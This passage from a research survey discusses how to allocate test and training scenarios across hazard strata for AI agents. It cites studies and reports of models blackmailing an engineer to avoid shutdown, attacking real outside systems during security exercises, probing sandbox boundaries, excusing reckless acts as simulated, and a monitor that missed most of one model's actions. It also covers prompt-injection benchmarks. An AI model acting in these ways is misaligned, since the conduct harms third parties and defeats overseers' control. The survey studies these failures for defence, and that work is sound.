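Without a cheaper model, the tester has to estimate variances from a pilot. Morikawa and colleagues showed how badly this can fail in their five-stratum simulation, then repeated the test on real data, using a text classifier's mistakes on CivilComments, a collection of online comments. They sorted the comments into five strata by the classifier's confidence. Its error rate ranged from 31.2% in the least confident stratum to 2.1% in the most confident. The table gives each rule's mean squared error as a multiple of the error under ideal Neyman allocation.

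| Rule | 100 labels | 400 labels | 2,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 1.01 | 1.08 | 1.21 |
| Neyman, from a pilot | 1.32 | 3.29 | 15.7 |
| Neyman, re-estimated after every label | 1.79 | 6.21 | 33.6 |
| Random draws of plausible variances (TS-Neyman) | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.08 |

(The value of 0.90 reflects chance, since Morikawa and colleagues ran only 500 repetitions.)

The two rules that use variance estimates directly fall further behind the ideal rule as the budget grows. Between 100 and 2,000 labels, the ideal rule's error should shrink about twentyfold. The error of the rule that re-estimates after every label grew 19-fold relative to the ideal, so it hardly shrank at all. A stratum with a clean pilot gets no more labels, so any error from its first few labels stays in the final estimate. With 2,000 labels, this rule put an average of 1,506 in the least confident stratum, compared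 with 703 under the ideal rule and 695 under TS-Neyman.

A slightly larger pilot solved the problem when outcomes varied continuously. With two pilot observations per stratum, the error of the re-estimating rule was 1.7 times the ideal for normally distributed outcomes and 3.0 times for uniformly distributed ones. With five observations, it was within 2% of the ideal in both cases. This remedy won't work for rare failures, because five rollouts will usually all miss the failure and give identical results, while five continuous measurements practically always differ.

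Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs*, studied the same problem for repeated attempts at individual tasks, which amounts to treating every task as its own stratum. They collected 1,024 attempts at each of 1,418 problems from six models, which gave accurate pass rates for 107 combinations of model and benchmark. They simulated evaluations with an average of 8 to 64 rollouts per task, using some as a pilot. The table gives the variance of the estimated score as a percentage of its variance when every task gets the same number of rollouts.

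| How the rule estimates each task's variance | 8 rollouts per task | 64 rollouts per task |
|---|---|---|
| True variance (ideal) | 40.7% | 39.3% |
| Pilot result used directly | 94.3% | 91.5% |
| Pilot result smoothed separately for each task | 89.6% | 67.0% |
| Pilot result smoothed using all tasks | 87.2% | 66.4% |

Using the pilot results directly captured only 10% to 14% of the possible gain, even though Shen and colleagues chose that rule's pilot size with hindsight. Suppose each task gets four pilot rollouts. If $S$ of $m$ rollouts succeed, the direct score for a task's variance is $S(m-S)/[m(m+1)]$, which is 0.2 for a task with two successes and zero for a task with four. Smoothing with a prior that treats every pass rate as equally likely changes the score to

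$$\frac{(S+1)(m-S+1)}{(m+2)(m+3)}$$

The scores are then 0.21 and 0.12. Further rollouts are proportional to the square roots of these scores, so the task with four successes gets about three quarters as many as the other task, instead of only the minimum.

The version that uses all tasks also estimates how common very easy and very hard tasks are in the benchmark. A safety tester should probably share this information only between scenarios of similar severity. Otherwise, thousands of clean routine rollouts would lower the estimated variance of high-stakes scenarios, which would then get fewer rollouts than they need.

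A pilot also takes time, because the tester can't fix the final allocation until the pilot's slowest rollout ends. Shen and colleagues reduced this delay by starting rollouts that the final allocation would probably include before the pilot had finished. With an average of 8 rollouts per task, their method still took 11% longer than an equal allocation of the same size. Adding enough rollouts to the equal allocation to roughly match their method's precision made it only 4% longer. With 64 rollouts per task, their method took 7% longer and the enlarged equal allocation took 43% longer, so their method was much faster for roughly the same precision. A tester with a small budget may therefore do better to use an equal allocation and run a few more rollouts of every task.

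### Extra weight and extra rollouts in training

Panaganti and colleagues trained three models on about 14,100 mathematics problems, sorted into bins by how often the model had recently solved them. They tested two methods against plain GRPO. Prompt-GDRO draws problems as usual but multiplies the advantages of those in bins with a high training loss. Rollout-GDRO leaves the advantages unchanged and moves rollouts between bins, keeping the average at four per problem. The table shows pass@8, the share of test problems that the model solves in at least one of eight attempts.

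| Model size | GRPO | Prompt-GDRO | Rollout-GDRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion parameters | 50.7% | 55.7% | 56.1% |
| 4 billion | 56.3% | 63.7% | 62.3% |
| 8 billion | 62.0% | 67.6% | 67.8% |

The gains are 9% to 13% in relative terms, or five to seven percentage points. Panaganti and colleagues report the best saved version from each run, which probably overstates the performance of all three methods. Pass@8 is also a poor measure of safety, because an agent that destroys the photographs in seven attempts out of eight would count as successful. But average accuracy over the eight attempts also rose in all 36 comparisons of model, method and benchmark, by 0.05 to 13 points.

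In a smaller test on MATH, a set of competition problems, Panaganti and colleagues measured accuracy in the worst group, which is closer to what a safety team cares about. That accuracy was 33.9% with plain GRPO, 37.7% with a class-based version of the adversary, and 39.6% with Prompt-GDRO. The class-based adversary concentrated its weight on about 12 groups, while Prompt-GDRO spread it over about 24.

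Prompt-GDRO's measure of difficulty would cause problems in safety training. It scores each bin by GRPO's own training loss, and the reward term of that loss vanishes when every attempt at a problem fails. Early in training, the extra weight went to problems that were easier than average for the model, not to the ones it never solved. A developer who wanted to upweight dangerous strata would need a different signal for the adversary, such as failure rate multiplied by severity.

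Nguyen and colleagues developed VIP, a method that assigns rollouts to individual problems. It predicts the model's success rate on each problem from its results on problems with similar wording, then divides the rollouts to minimise the variance of the gradient. They trained three models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters with and without VIP, using two methods related to GRPO (Dr. GRPO and RLOO) and an average of 8 or 16 rollouts per problem. They tested the models on the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME, a mathematics competition with 30 problems a year. With VIP, average accuracy over 32 attempts rose in 19 of the 24 comparisons, fell in three and stayed the same in two, for a mean gain of about two percentage points. Individual results can vary widely with so few problems. In one comparison, the share of problems solved at least once in 32 attempts fell from 45% to 34%.

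One experiment with VIP kept the predictor and changed only the allocation rule while training a 1.5-billion-parameter model with RLOO. Average accuracy on the 2024 problems was 3.4% with equal rollouts, 4.9% with a rule called "inverse variance", 6.8% with one called "inverse accuracy" and 9.7% with VIP. If the "inverse variance" rule does what its name suggests, it favours the problems with the least varied outcomes, which is the opposite of Neyman allocation. It still beat equal rollouts on this test, so some of the difference between the rules is probably due to chance.

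In the experiment closest to agent training, a three-billion-parameter model was trained to use a search tool. On Bamboogle, a test of 125 questions that require combining facts, VIP raised the number of correct answers from 25 to 29 with Dr. GRPO and from 13 to 22 with RLOO. For the file-clearing agent, however, the predictor would need a description of the starting state as well as the wording of the task.

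Fang and colleagues combined variable rollouts with a rule that strengthens updates for correct words the model already favours and dampens unusually large updates. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, first-attempt accuracy averaged over six mathematics benchmarks rose from 29.0% under GRPO to 32.7%. The best competing method, which adjusts advantages without reallocating rollouts, reached 31.7%. Because the method differs from GRPO in both ways, the comparison can't show how much of the gain came from the allocation.

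All three training studies allocate effort by current difficulty. Unlike difficulty, the severity of a failure doesn't depend on how well the agent performs. Deleting the only copy of a photograph, for example, remains irreversible as the model learns. Variance-based rules also give few rollouts to scenarios that the agent rarely fails, even when those failures are catastrophic. The gains therefore support allocating more effort where outcomes vary, but they don't show whether sorting scenarios by harm or severity improves an agent's safety.

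### The missing experiment

None of these six studies varies the sampling rates of harm or severity strata in agent safety training while holding everything else fixed. In the closest comparisons, Kang and colleagues varied the mix of refusals and avoided hazards among recorded examples, Zheng and colleagues varied the share of safe examples for a classifier, and Reflection reported before-and-after figures for a single mix.

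A minimal version of the experiment would start from one agent and use the same scenarios, reward, number of rollouts and number of training steps throughout. Only the sampling rates would differ. With the three strata from the survey example, proportional, square-root and equal allocation give widely spaced rates for the high-stakes stratum:

| Allocation | Routine | Moderate | High-stakes | Average high-stakes places in a batch of 64 |
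|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 90% | 9% | 1% | 0.6 |
| Square-root power | 70% | 22% | 7% | 4.7 |
| Equal | 33% | 33% | 33% | 21.3 |

Over 300 batches, equal allocation would draw about 6,400 high-stakes scenarios and proportional allocation about 190. The high-stakes stratum would need several hundred distinct scenarios, or the agent trained with equal allocation might memorise them.

After training, the developer would test every agent on the same new scenarios and report, for each stratum, how often the agent acts unsafely, how often it over-refuses, and how often it completes a legitimate task. A single average would not show which allocation rule works better, because it would depend mainly on how the developer weighted the strata.

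Detecting a fall in unsafe actions from 10% to 5% in one stratum with 80% probability takes about 430 independent test scenarios per agent. Detecting a fall from 1% to 0.5% takes about 4,700, so the experiment could provide little evidence about the rarest catastrophes. Agents trained with the same allocation will also differ by chance, so the developer should train at least three with each allocation. With eight rollouts per scenario, nine such runs would use about 1.4 million training rollouts.

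Difficulty could still confound the result. If the agent initially fails about half of the high-stakes scenarios, sampling more of them would give it more useful practice whatever the severity labels meant, for the same reason that Panaganti and colleagues' methods worked. The developer can check this by recording how many scenarios in each stratum produced a learning signal. A fourth allocation, based on failure rates alone, would test this explanation directly.

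The case for oversampling severe strata would be strong if unsafe actions became rarer as the high-stakes rate rose and the agents completed harmless tasks as often as before. If the agents also abandoned more harmless tasks, the extra scenarios would mostly have made them overcautious, the same trade-off between safety and helpfulness that Plaut found. If the square-root allocation achieved nearly as much as the equal one, a modest minimum for severe strata would be enough, and developers would have less need to agree on an exact severity scale.

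## Experiments, incidents and audits on hazards the groups miss

Every allocation rule divides a batch among the strata on the developer's list. A hazard that none of those strata describes is therefore never sampled, whichever rule the developer uses.

In testing, leaving a hazard out of the strata biases the estimate of average harm. In the three-stratum survey example, with harm values of 1, 10 and 1,000, the average harm was 3.1 units per scenario. Suppose that 0.5% of real use involves a hazard outside those strata, that the agent fails 40% of these scenarios, and that each failure causes 1,000 units of harm. The true average is then about 5.1. A tester who samples only the three strata will still estimate 3.1, and extra rollouts will narrow the confidence interval around that figure without correcting it.

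The agent is not trained on the missing stratum, so it becomes safer there only if its training on the listed strata happens to generalize.

When the developer generates scenarios from the list of strata, the agent never encounters a hazard the list omits. A developer who sorts real requests instead will put those that don't fit into whichever stratum seems closest. The agent then encounters the hazard at a rate nobody chose, and the grader may be checking for a different danger.

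### Missing categories, missing axes and unfamiliar settings

Suppose the developer of the file-clearing agent sorts scenarios by severity and kind of harm, and lists lost data, lost money and leaked information as the harms. If the agent leaves a scheduled job running after it finishes the task, that hazard fits none of them. The list is missing a category, which the developer can fix by adding a fourth kind of harm.

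A missing axis is harder to notice because every scenario still fits into an existing cell. The developer may have filled every cell with scenarios in which the agent types commands, and have none in which it clicks through a file manager. No cell looks empty until someone records which interface each scenario uses. Adding interface as an axis, with these two values, doubles the number of cells.

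A hazard from a known category can also appear in an unfamiliar setting. For example, an agent that has practised avoiding data loss only in home directories may have to clear a hospital's archive of scans. The sampling scheme already has a cell for this hazard, but the cell needs more varied scenarios.

### Safety training without tools

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes what amounts to a missing axis in the training of Anthropic's Claude 4 models. In tests set in fictional companies, these models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. The researchers considered whether safety training had accidentally rewarded such behaviour, other training had caused it, or safety training had left a gap. They concluded that a gap was largely responsible. Nearly all the safety training had consisted of chat without tools, but in the test the model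 had tools and acted on its own.

To test whether variety would help, researchers altered existing reinforcement-learning environments in which a user makes a harmful request. They kept the user's message but added tool definitions and more varied system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. The tools were never useful for the task. Including these altered environments in the training mix made the model improve faster on the tests of misconduct. The gain is described as "small but significant" in the paper's results section and as substantial in its introduction, so it is safer to treat it as modest.

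The experiment changed tools and system prompts together, so it can't show which of them helped. Some of the new system prompts also made the scenarios harder by describing circumstances in which the harmful request would be acceptable. Still, adding an axis this way takes little work, since the developer can reuse every existing request.

In separate experiments, the researchers trained Claude Sonnet 4 to imitate example responses. They then measured how often it misbehaved in three tests, which gave it the chance to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime.

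| Training examples | Size (tokens) | Misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| No additional training | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, with misconduct filtered out | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with more ethical reasoning in the responses | about 30 million | about 3% |
| The same kind, in a larger set | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas of their own | 3 million | 1% or less |

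In the second row, about 10,000 examples closely resembled the test and all showed good behaviour, yet misconduct fell by only a third. A model can therefore learn little from a stratum with plenty of scenarios. The results depended heavily on the responses. When Kutasov and colleagues skipped the step in which a model rewrote the advice to fit Anthropic's written principles for Claude, misconduct rose to 19%.

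In the advice examples, the user faces a dilemma but the AI does not. These examples worked with about a twenty-eighth as much text as the largest set of dilemmas resembling the test, and the resulting model also did best on a broader automated assessment. Training on dilemmas that resembled the test was less reliable. Claude Sonnet 4.5 received such training and almost never blackmailed anyone, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not received it. Adding examples to one stratum can therefore produce a good test result without fixing the wider problem.

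These experiments concern deliberate misconduct, where one principle (a good goal doesn't justify wrong means) covers many situations. An agent about to delete a folder may accept that principle and still not know that the folder has no backup. It has to learn to check for one, which advice about ethics may not teach.

### Four withheld topics

A more direct way to test coverage is to remove categories from training and measure the effect. Islam and Surdeanu (2026) did this in *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* with an 86-million-parameter classifier that labels user prompts as safe or unsafe. They trained it once on a full dataset and once without examples of four randomly chosen risk topics. They scored it by F1, which combines the share of unsafe prompts it flags with the share of flagged prompts that are unsafe.

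| Topic | In training | Withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Disinformation | 98.9% | 98.9% |
| Fraud and assisting illegal activities | 89.9% | 88.9% |
| Violence and physical harm | 98.7% | 100.0% |
| Copyright violations | 87.3% | 62.2% |

The classifier's performance held up on three topics without training examples from them. Islam and Surdeanu consider an F1 of 62.2% still reasonable for an unseen topic, but F1 can understate such a drop. If the copyright test contained only unsafe prompts, so that no alarm could be false, the share the classifier caught fell from about 77% to about 45%.

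One likely reason is that requests for violence or fraud resemble other harmful requests, while a request to reproduce a song's lyrics looks like an ordinary request for text. If so, the hazards that look least like the others most need their own stratum, though four topics are too few to establish this.

The result is weak evidence about agents. The classifier reads a single prompt and takes no actions, so it never has to inspect the surroundings that can make a harmless request dangerous. An agent can also recognise a danger and still act unsafely. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) cites SafePro, a test of agents doing professional work, in which most models acted unsafely in around half of cases or more. The models often knew what was unsafe but didn't act on that knowledge.

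### How far safe behaviour carries over

If safe behaviour generalises, a developer doesn't need to list every hazard. *RUBAS* provides some of the best evidence from agents. Loye and colleagues trained on scenarios from their own categories and tested on four benchmarks built by others. The average risk fell for all three models, but the individual results were uneven.

| Test | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B | GLM-4.7-Flash |
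|---|---|---|---|
| AgentHarm: openly malicious requests | 52.9 → 0.0 | 57.8 → 0.0 | 23.6 → 2.5 |
| Agent-SafetyBench: many kinds of unsafe action | 61.1 → 16.3 | 59.3 → 21.0 | 54.7 → 40.4 |
| InjecAgent: instructions planted in tool results | 5.5 → 0.1 | 2.9 → 0.0 | 0.4 → 0.0 |
| Agent Security Bench: direct prompt injection | 91.3 → 47.3 | 99.0 → 78.0 | 69.5 → 69.8 |

All three models almost stopped complying with openly malicious requests. Resistance to direct prompt injection, in which an attacker adds instructions to the prompt itself, improved by half in one model and not at all in another. The training environments came from several benchmarks and datasets, so the tests may also have been more familiar to the models than they appear.

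Generalisation therefore makes a missing category less harmful, but by an amount that is hard to predict. Zhou and colleagues likewise found that their agents did only slightly worse on kinds of harm left out of training. Carrying caution over to a new way of acting seems harder, since Claude 4's chat training didn't protect it well once it had tools. The robot-plan classifier in *PlanGuard* did better on new scenes than on new hazards, but this doesn't contradict the point about new ways of acting, because the scenes were only new places and the task and form of input stayed the same.

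### The gap in graphical interfaces

Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 reports a similar gap between types of tool. When the model used a computer's graphical interface, testers found forms of misuse that were absent or rarer when it worked through text. Anthropic inferred that its standard alignment training was probably less effective in graphical settings.

The system card suggests that an agent that is cautious in one interface may not be cautious in another. This is a reason to record which interface each scenario uses, although the interface is a poor guide to how much damage a tool can do. If every high-stakes scenario uses text commands, the agent may still be careless when it uses a mouse, even if the severe strata are full.

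A developer could test this without adding harm categories by giving the agent the same dangerous requests through a command line and a desktop. If the failure rates differ, the interface should be its own axis, or each interface should at least get a minimum share of the severe strata. Otherwise, the extra cells aren't worth adding.

### Agents that acted on real systems

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to outside computer systems. All four happened during security exercises built by the same outside partner. Each exercise required the model to break into a practice target and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The prompts stated that the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

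Anthropic's first account, in July, suggested that the models had attacked real systems because they believed them to be simulated. The September assessment withdrew this as too strong, and the four cases turned out to differ:

- Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that its surroundings were simulated, despite considerable evidence that they were real. When researchers replayed the episode with clearer signs of reality, its actions hardly changed until the evidence was unambiguous.
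- An internal research model tested whether the internet was real and wrongly concluded that it was a replica. It stopped its attack when it recognised the mistake, although in most replays it continued.
- Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise included it.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 never described the systems as simulated. It treated them as part of the exercise.

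An axis for realism, with clearly simulated, clearly real and ambiguous settings, would have helped catch these failures in Mythos 5 and the research model, but probably not in Opus 4.7. Opus 4.7 acted against the real company in about 69% of replays. Stronger evidence that the company was real left the rate at 67%, whereas a notice that access wasn't permitted cut it to 23% and an explicit instruction from the operator cut it to zero. A more useful axis for Opus 4.7 would have been how clearly the scenario defines what the agent is authorised to do.

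In several of the cases, the model also couldn't finish its task by permitted means, or had tried and failed. Opus 4.7 took about 1,800 actions against its intended target before it looked elsewhere. The early Opus 4.6 had accidentally made its target unreachable and tried eight times to give up, but a fault in the test software kept the exercise running. Anthropic says it had never tested a security exercise that both mixed signs of simulation and reality and had no permitted solution.

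Anthropic doesn't discuss the incidents in terms of strata, but one can infer from its account that the most useful addition would have been an axis for whether the agent can finish the task by permitted means, crossed with how clearly the scenario states the agent's authority. With both axes, a developer would have seen that it had no scenarios where the task can't be finished by permitted means and the agent's authority is vague. This inference relies on hindsight, because before the incidents the developer could have thought of dozens of other axes and would have had little reason to prefer this one.

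A stratum for cyberattacks alone would have been too narrow. Anthropic later built simulated tasks in ordinary software and data engineering that no model could complete without probing or crossing the boundary of its sandbox, the isolated system it was supposed to stay in. Mythos 5 tried to cross the boundary in 59% of runs, while the newer Mythos 5.1 never tried.

### Impossible tasks in training

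Anthropic had already prepared training environments for this situation. Each was an ordinary task changed to be impossible for a legitimate reason, and the model was rewarded only for accepting failure without trying to get around the obstacle. Anthropic trained one version of Mythos 5 with a few of these environments and another without them, and released the second. It suspected that the environments made the model lazy, and employees found the version trained without them more usable. Anthropic now calls leaving them out a mistake.

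A later experiment took a copy of Mythos 5 saved midway through reinforcement learning and continued training it with a broader set of alignment environments. A model grader scored how far this version, the saved copy and the released Mythos 5 explained away evidence or rules that stood in their way, on a scale from 1 (best) to 10. The saved copy averaged about 5.2, the released Mythos 5 about 4.1 and the version with more alignment environments about 2.8. This suggests adding a missing kind of scenario helps, but the set included several kinds of environment, so the gain may not come from impossible tasks in particular.

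A developer may also be sampling the missing cell without knowing it, because a broken scenario that can't be solved honestly is also an impossible task. Its grader, however, may reward cheating. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), a review in April flagged more than 10% of the environments in its production mix for faults such as broken tasks and exploitable rewards. In about 0.025% of its training episodes, Mythos 5 excused reckless or dishonest acts on the grounds that the setting was simulated. These episodes were concentrated in a group of graphical computer tasks, some of which could no longer be solved as intended because of a fault.

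To study how exploitable rewards affect a model, Anthropic trained a variant of Claude Opus 4.8 on 80 environments that had them. In a simplified simulation of a real attack by another company's agents, the variant attacked an outside service in 38% of runs, while none of eight production models did so in any run. Developers therefore have to check what the agent learns from a sparse or unlabelled group, as well as how often it sees that group.

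### Audits of benchmark coverage

Li, Fung and colleagues audited 40 agent safety benchmarks, published between April 2023 and March 2026, for their coverage of ten categories of risk. They rated coverage high for tool misuse, privacy, memory and risks among several agents, moderate to high for loss of human control, and moderate for harmful requests, prompt injection and agents that pursue a goal in unintended ways. Coverage was low for effects on the wider environment, such as compromised software suppliers, and very low for robustness failures, such as acting safely in one situation but unsafely in an equivalent one.

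The review also records how each benchmark tests an agent, which makes missing axes easier to see:

| Property | Number of the 40 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Run in a basic sandbox | 34 |
| Run on live systems | 1 |
| Give the agent only a fixed, limited set of tools | 26 |
| Probe the agent's own tendencies, such as resisting shutdown | 6 |
| Measure safety without measuring usefulness | 24 |

A category with high coverage may have been tested almost entirely in one kind of setting. Sandbox tests alone can't show whether an agent behaves differently on real systems, which is what mattered in several of Anthropic's incidents. Live tests are riskier to run, so the shortage of them is partly deliberate.

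Li, Fung and colleagues then ran twelve models on four benchmarks and compared the safety rankings. They measured agreement with Kendall's W, which ranges from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings. The result was 0.10, statistically indistinguishable from chance. A model that ranks well on one kind of danger may rank poorly on another. With only four benchmarks, the test could have missed moderate agreement. The coverage ratings also rest mainly on one author's judgement, and the language models that checked them saw his answers first.

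### Measuring what a benchmark leaves untested

In *Who Tests the Testers?*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026) tried to measure the gaps in a benchmark rather than list them. Their method, SafeAudit, turns each unsafe case in the benchmark into a short rule about what the agent must or must not do, then selects a small set of rules that together prevent all the unsafe cases. A language model then writes 500 new scenarios for the same tools, and the agent attempts them with the rules added to its instructions. The "uncovered rate" is the share of new scenarios in which the agent still acts unsafely despite all the rules.

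One new scenario required an agent to use the payment link in the email that contained the invoice. The agent replied to the correct email but took the link from a different, possibly malicious email. The tools were familiar, but no benchmark rule covered this mistake.

The researchers report that existing benchmarks miss more than 20% of unsafe interaction patterns, but their results vary widely. With GPT-4o-mini as the agent, the share missed ranged from 42% to 78% in environments from the benchmark ToolSafety, but only from 13% to 19% in those from AgentHarm. The AgentHarm results stayed below 20% for all three models tested there. With GPT-5, the share missed was between 7% and 13% in five environments from Agent-SafetyBench.

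The uncovered rate depends on the agent as well as the benchmark. For email tasks from Agent-SafetyBench, it was 56.4% with GPT-4o-mini and 9.8% with GPT-5, although the benchmark's coverage was the same. GPT-5 was presumably better at applying a rule to a case the rule's author hadn't foreseen. The automatic judge is accurate about 91.5% of the time, so its errors could account for much of GPT-5's low rate.

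As SafeAudit generated more scenarios, the uncovered rate rose and then levelled off. The generator may have stopped producing new kinds of scenario before it had found every danger. Chen, Yan and colleagues accept that the space of unsafe interactions is unbounded, and they claim only a relative measure of completeness. A developer can use this measure to compare two sets of strata with the same agent and the same generator.

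### A reserved share for hazards that fit nowhere

A residual stratum lets training sample hazards that the category list omits. The developer can fill it with incidents, complaints, testers' findings, and scenarios that annotators couldn't agree how to classify. A generator that works from the list can't fill it, because the list doesn't include those hazards.

Reserving two of the 64 places in each batch for the stratum would give it about 3% of training, or 2,000 draws over 1,000 batches. If the stratum holds only 40 scenarios, the agent will train on each one an average of 50 times and may memorise it, so the developer should keep adding scenarios or lower the share.

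The scenarios in a residual stratum have little in common, which may make them harder to learn from. Of the 14 topics in Islam and Surdeanu's full classifier, "others" had the second-lowest F1 score, at 79.8%. The stratum also can't contain hazards that nobody has encountered. It mainly helps by keeping odd cases from being hidden in the wrong group and collecting them where someone may notice a pattern.

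### Changing the strata after an incident

When several residual scenarios share a cause, the developer can give them their own stratum. An existing stratum needs splitting if the agent's failure rate within it depends strongly on an unrecorded property. Suppose the agent fails 2% of data-loss scenarios when it uses text commands and 20% when it uses a graphical interface. The stratum's average failure rate doesn't show this difference, and drawing more scenarios from the combined stratum may mostly give the agent more practice with text commands.

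Copying the incident into training is a poor remedy because a model can learn to pass scenarios resembling a known failure while similar failures continue elsewhere, as the experiments on Claude's blackmail show. It is better to train on varied scenarios with the same underlying difficulty and keep close copies of the incident for testing. Anthropic has added impossible security exercises and sandbox tasks to its pre-release tests and is expanding the related training.

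### Searching without a list

In open-ended red-teaming, people or models look for any way the agent can cause harm, without being assigned a category. SafeAudit uses a partly structured version, in which a generator starts with sequences of tool calls that a user might need and identifies what could go wrong when the agent looks something up, acts on it or checks the result. For email tasks with GPT-4o-mini, this method produced an uncovered rate of 56.4%, compared with 31.8% when the researchers simply asked a model for unsafe situations.

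For the file-clearing agent, the search might begin with the steps of listing folders, checking for backups, deleting files and confirming the deletion. At the confirmation step, the tester may notice that the agent reports success without checking whether it also deleted files shared with a colleague. The tester can find this hazard without already having a category for harm to people who share the folder.

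Red-teaming can miss hazards too. Anthropic audited its models before release but missed the conditions behind the incidents. Testers also choose what to try, so the number of problems they find is a poor measure of how common those problems are in real use.

### Estimating how much remains unseen

A log of incidents can give a rough idea of how often new kinds will appear. The Good–Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, uses the number of types that have occurred exactly once. Suppose a developer has logged 500 incidents, and 12 of them are the only ones of their type. If $N_1$ is the number of such incidents and $n$ the total, the estimated share of future incidents that will be of a new type is

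$$\frac{N_1}{n} = \frac{12}{500} = 2.4\%$$

To see why, we can remove one incident from the log at random. The probability that the other 499 include none of its type, so that it would have been new to the log, is 12/500. If type $i$ makes up a fraction $p_i$ of all incidents, the expected share belonging to types absent from the log is $\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)^n$. The expected value of $N_1/n$ is $\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)^{n-1}$, which is almost the same.

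The estimate is uncertain even when its assumptions hold. If five other types occurred exactly twice, a standard approximation gives a standard error of about 0.9 percentage points, so the true share could plausibly be from 0.6% to 4.2%. The estimate also does not measure how severe the new types will be.

The calculation assumes that incidents are independent, that the mix of types stays the same, that the log records every type equally well, and that the developer defines types consistently. For Anthropic's four incidents, the estimate is 100% if each counts as its own type, since every type then occurred once, and zero if all four count as "a security exercise wrongly connected to the internet". The Opus 4.7 incident consisted of four runs of one exercise, all directed at the same company, so the runs were not independent. Counting them separately would add entries to the log but little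 information.

The estimate assumes a fixed mix of incident types, which no longer holds when the agent changes. If retraining halves the number of incidents of known types and doesn't affect the others, the unseen share rises from 2.4% to about 4.7%. A new payment tool could also introduce hazards that were impossible when the developer collected the log, and the estimate can't account for those. The developer should therefore start a new count after any major change to the agent or its tools, even though this leaves fewer incidents to work with.

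Missed incidents cause a further error, because unfamiliar types are probably the easiest to miss. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, found three of the incidents but overlooked a set of transcripts that contained the fourth. One of Anthropic's monitors also flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions during the most serious incident, because the model's written reasoning led it to treat the setting as simulated. Without that reasoning, the monitor flagged about half. If a log catches 90% of incidents of familiar types but only 30% of unfamiliar ones, unfamiliar types that make up 2.4% of logged incidents would make up about 7% of actual ones.
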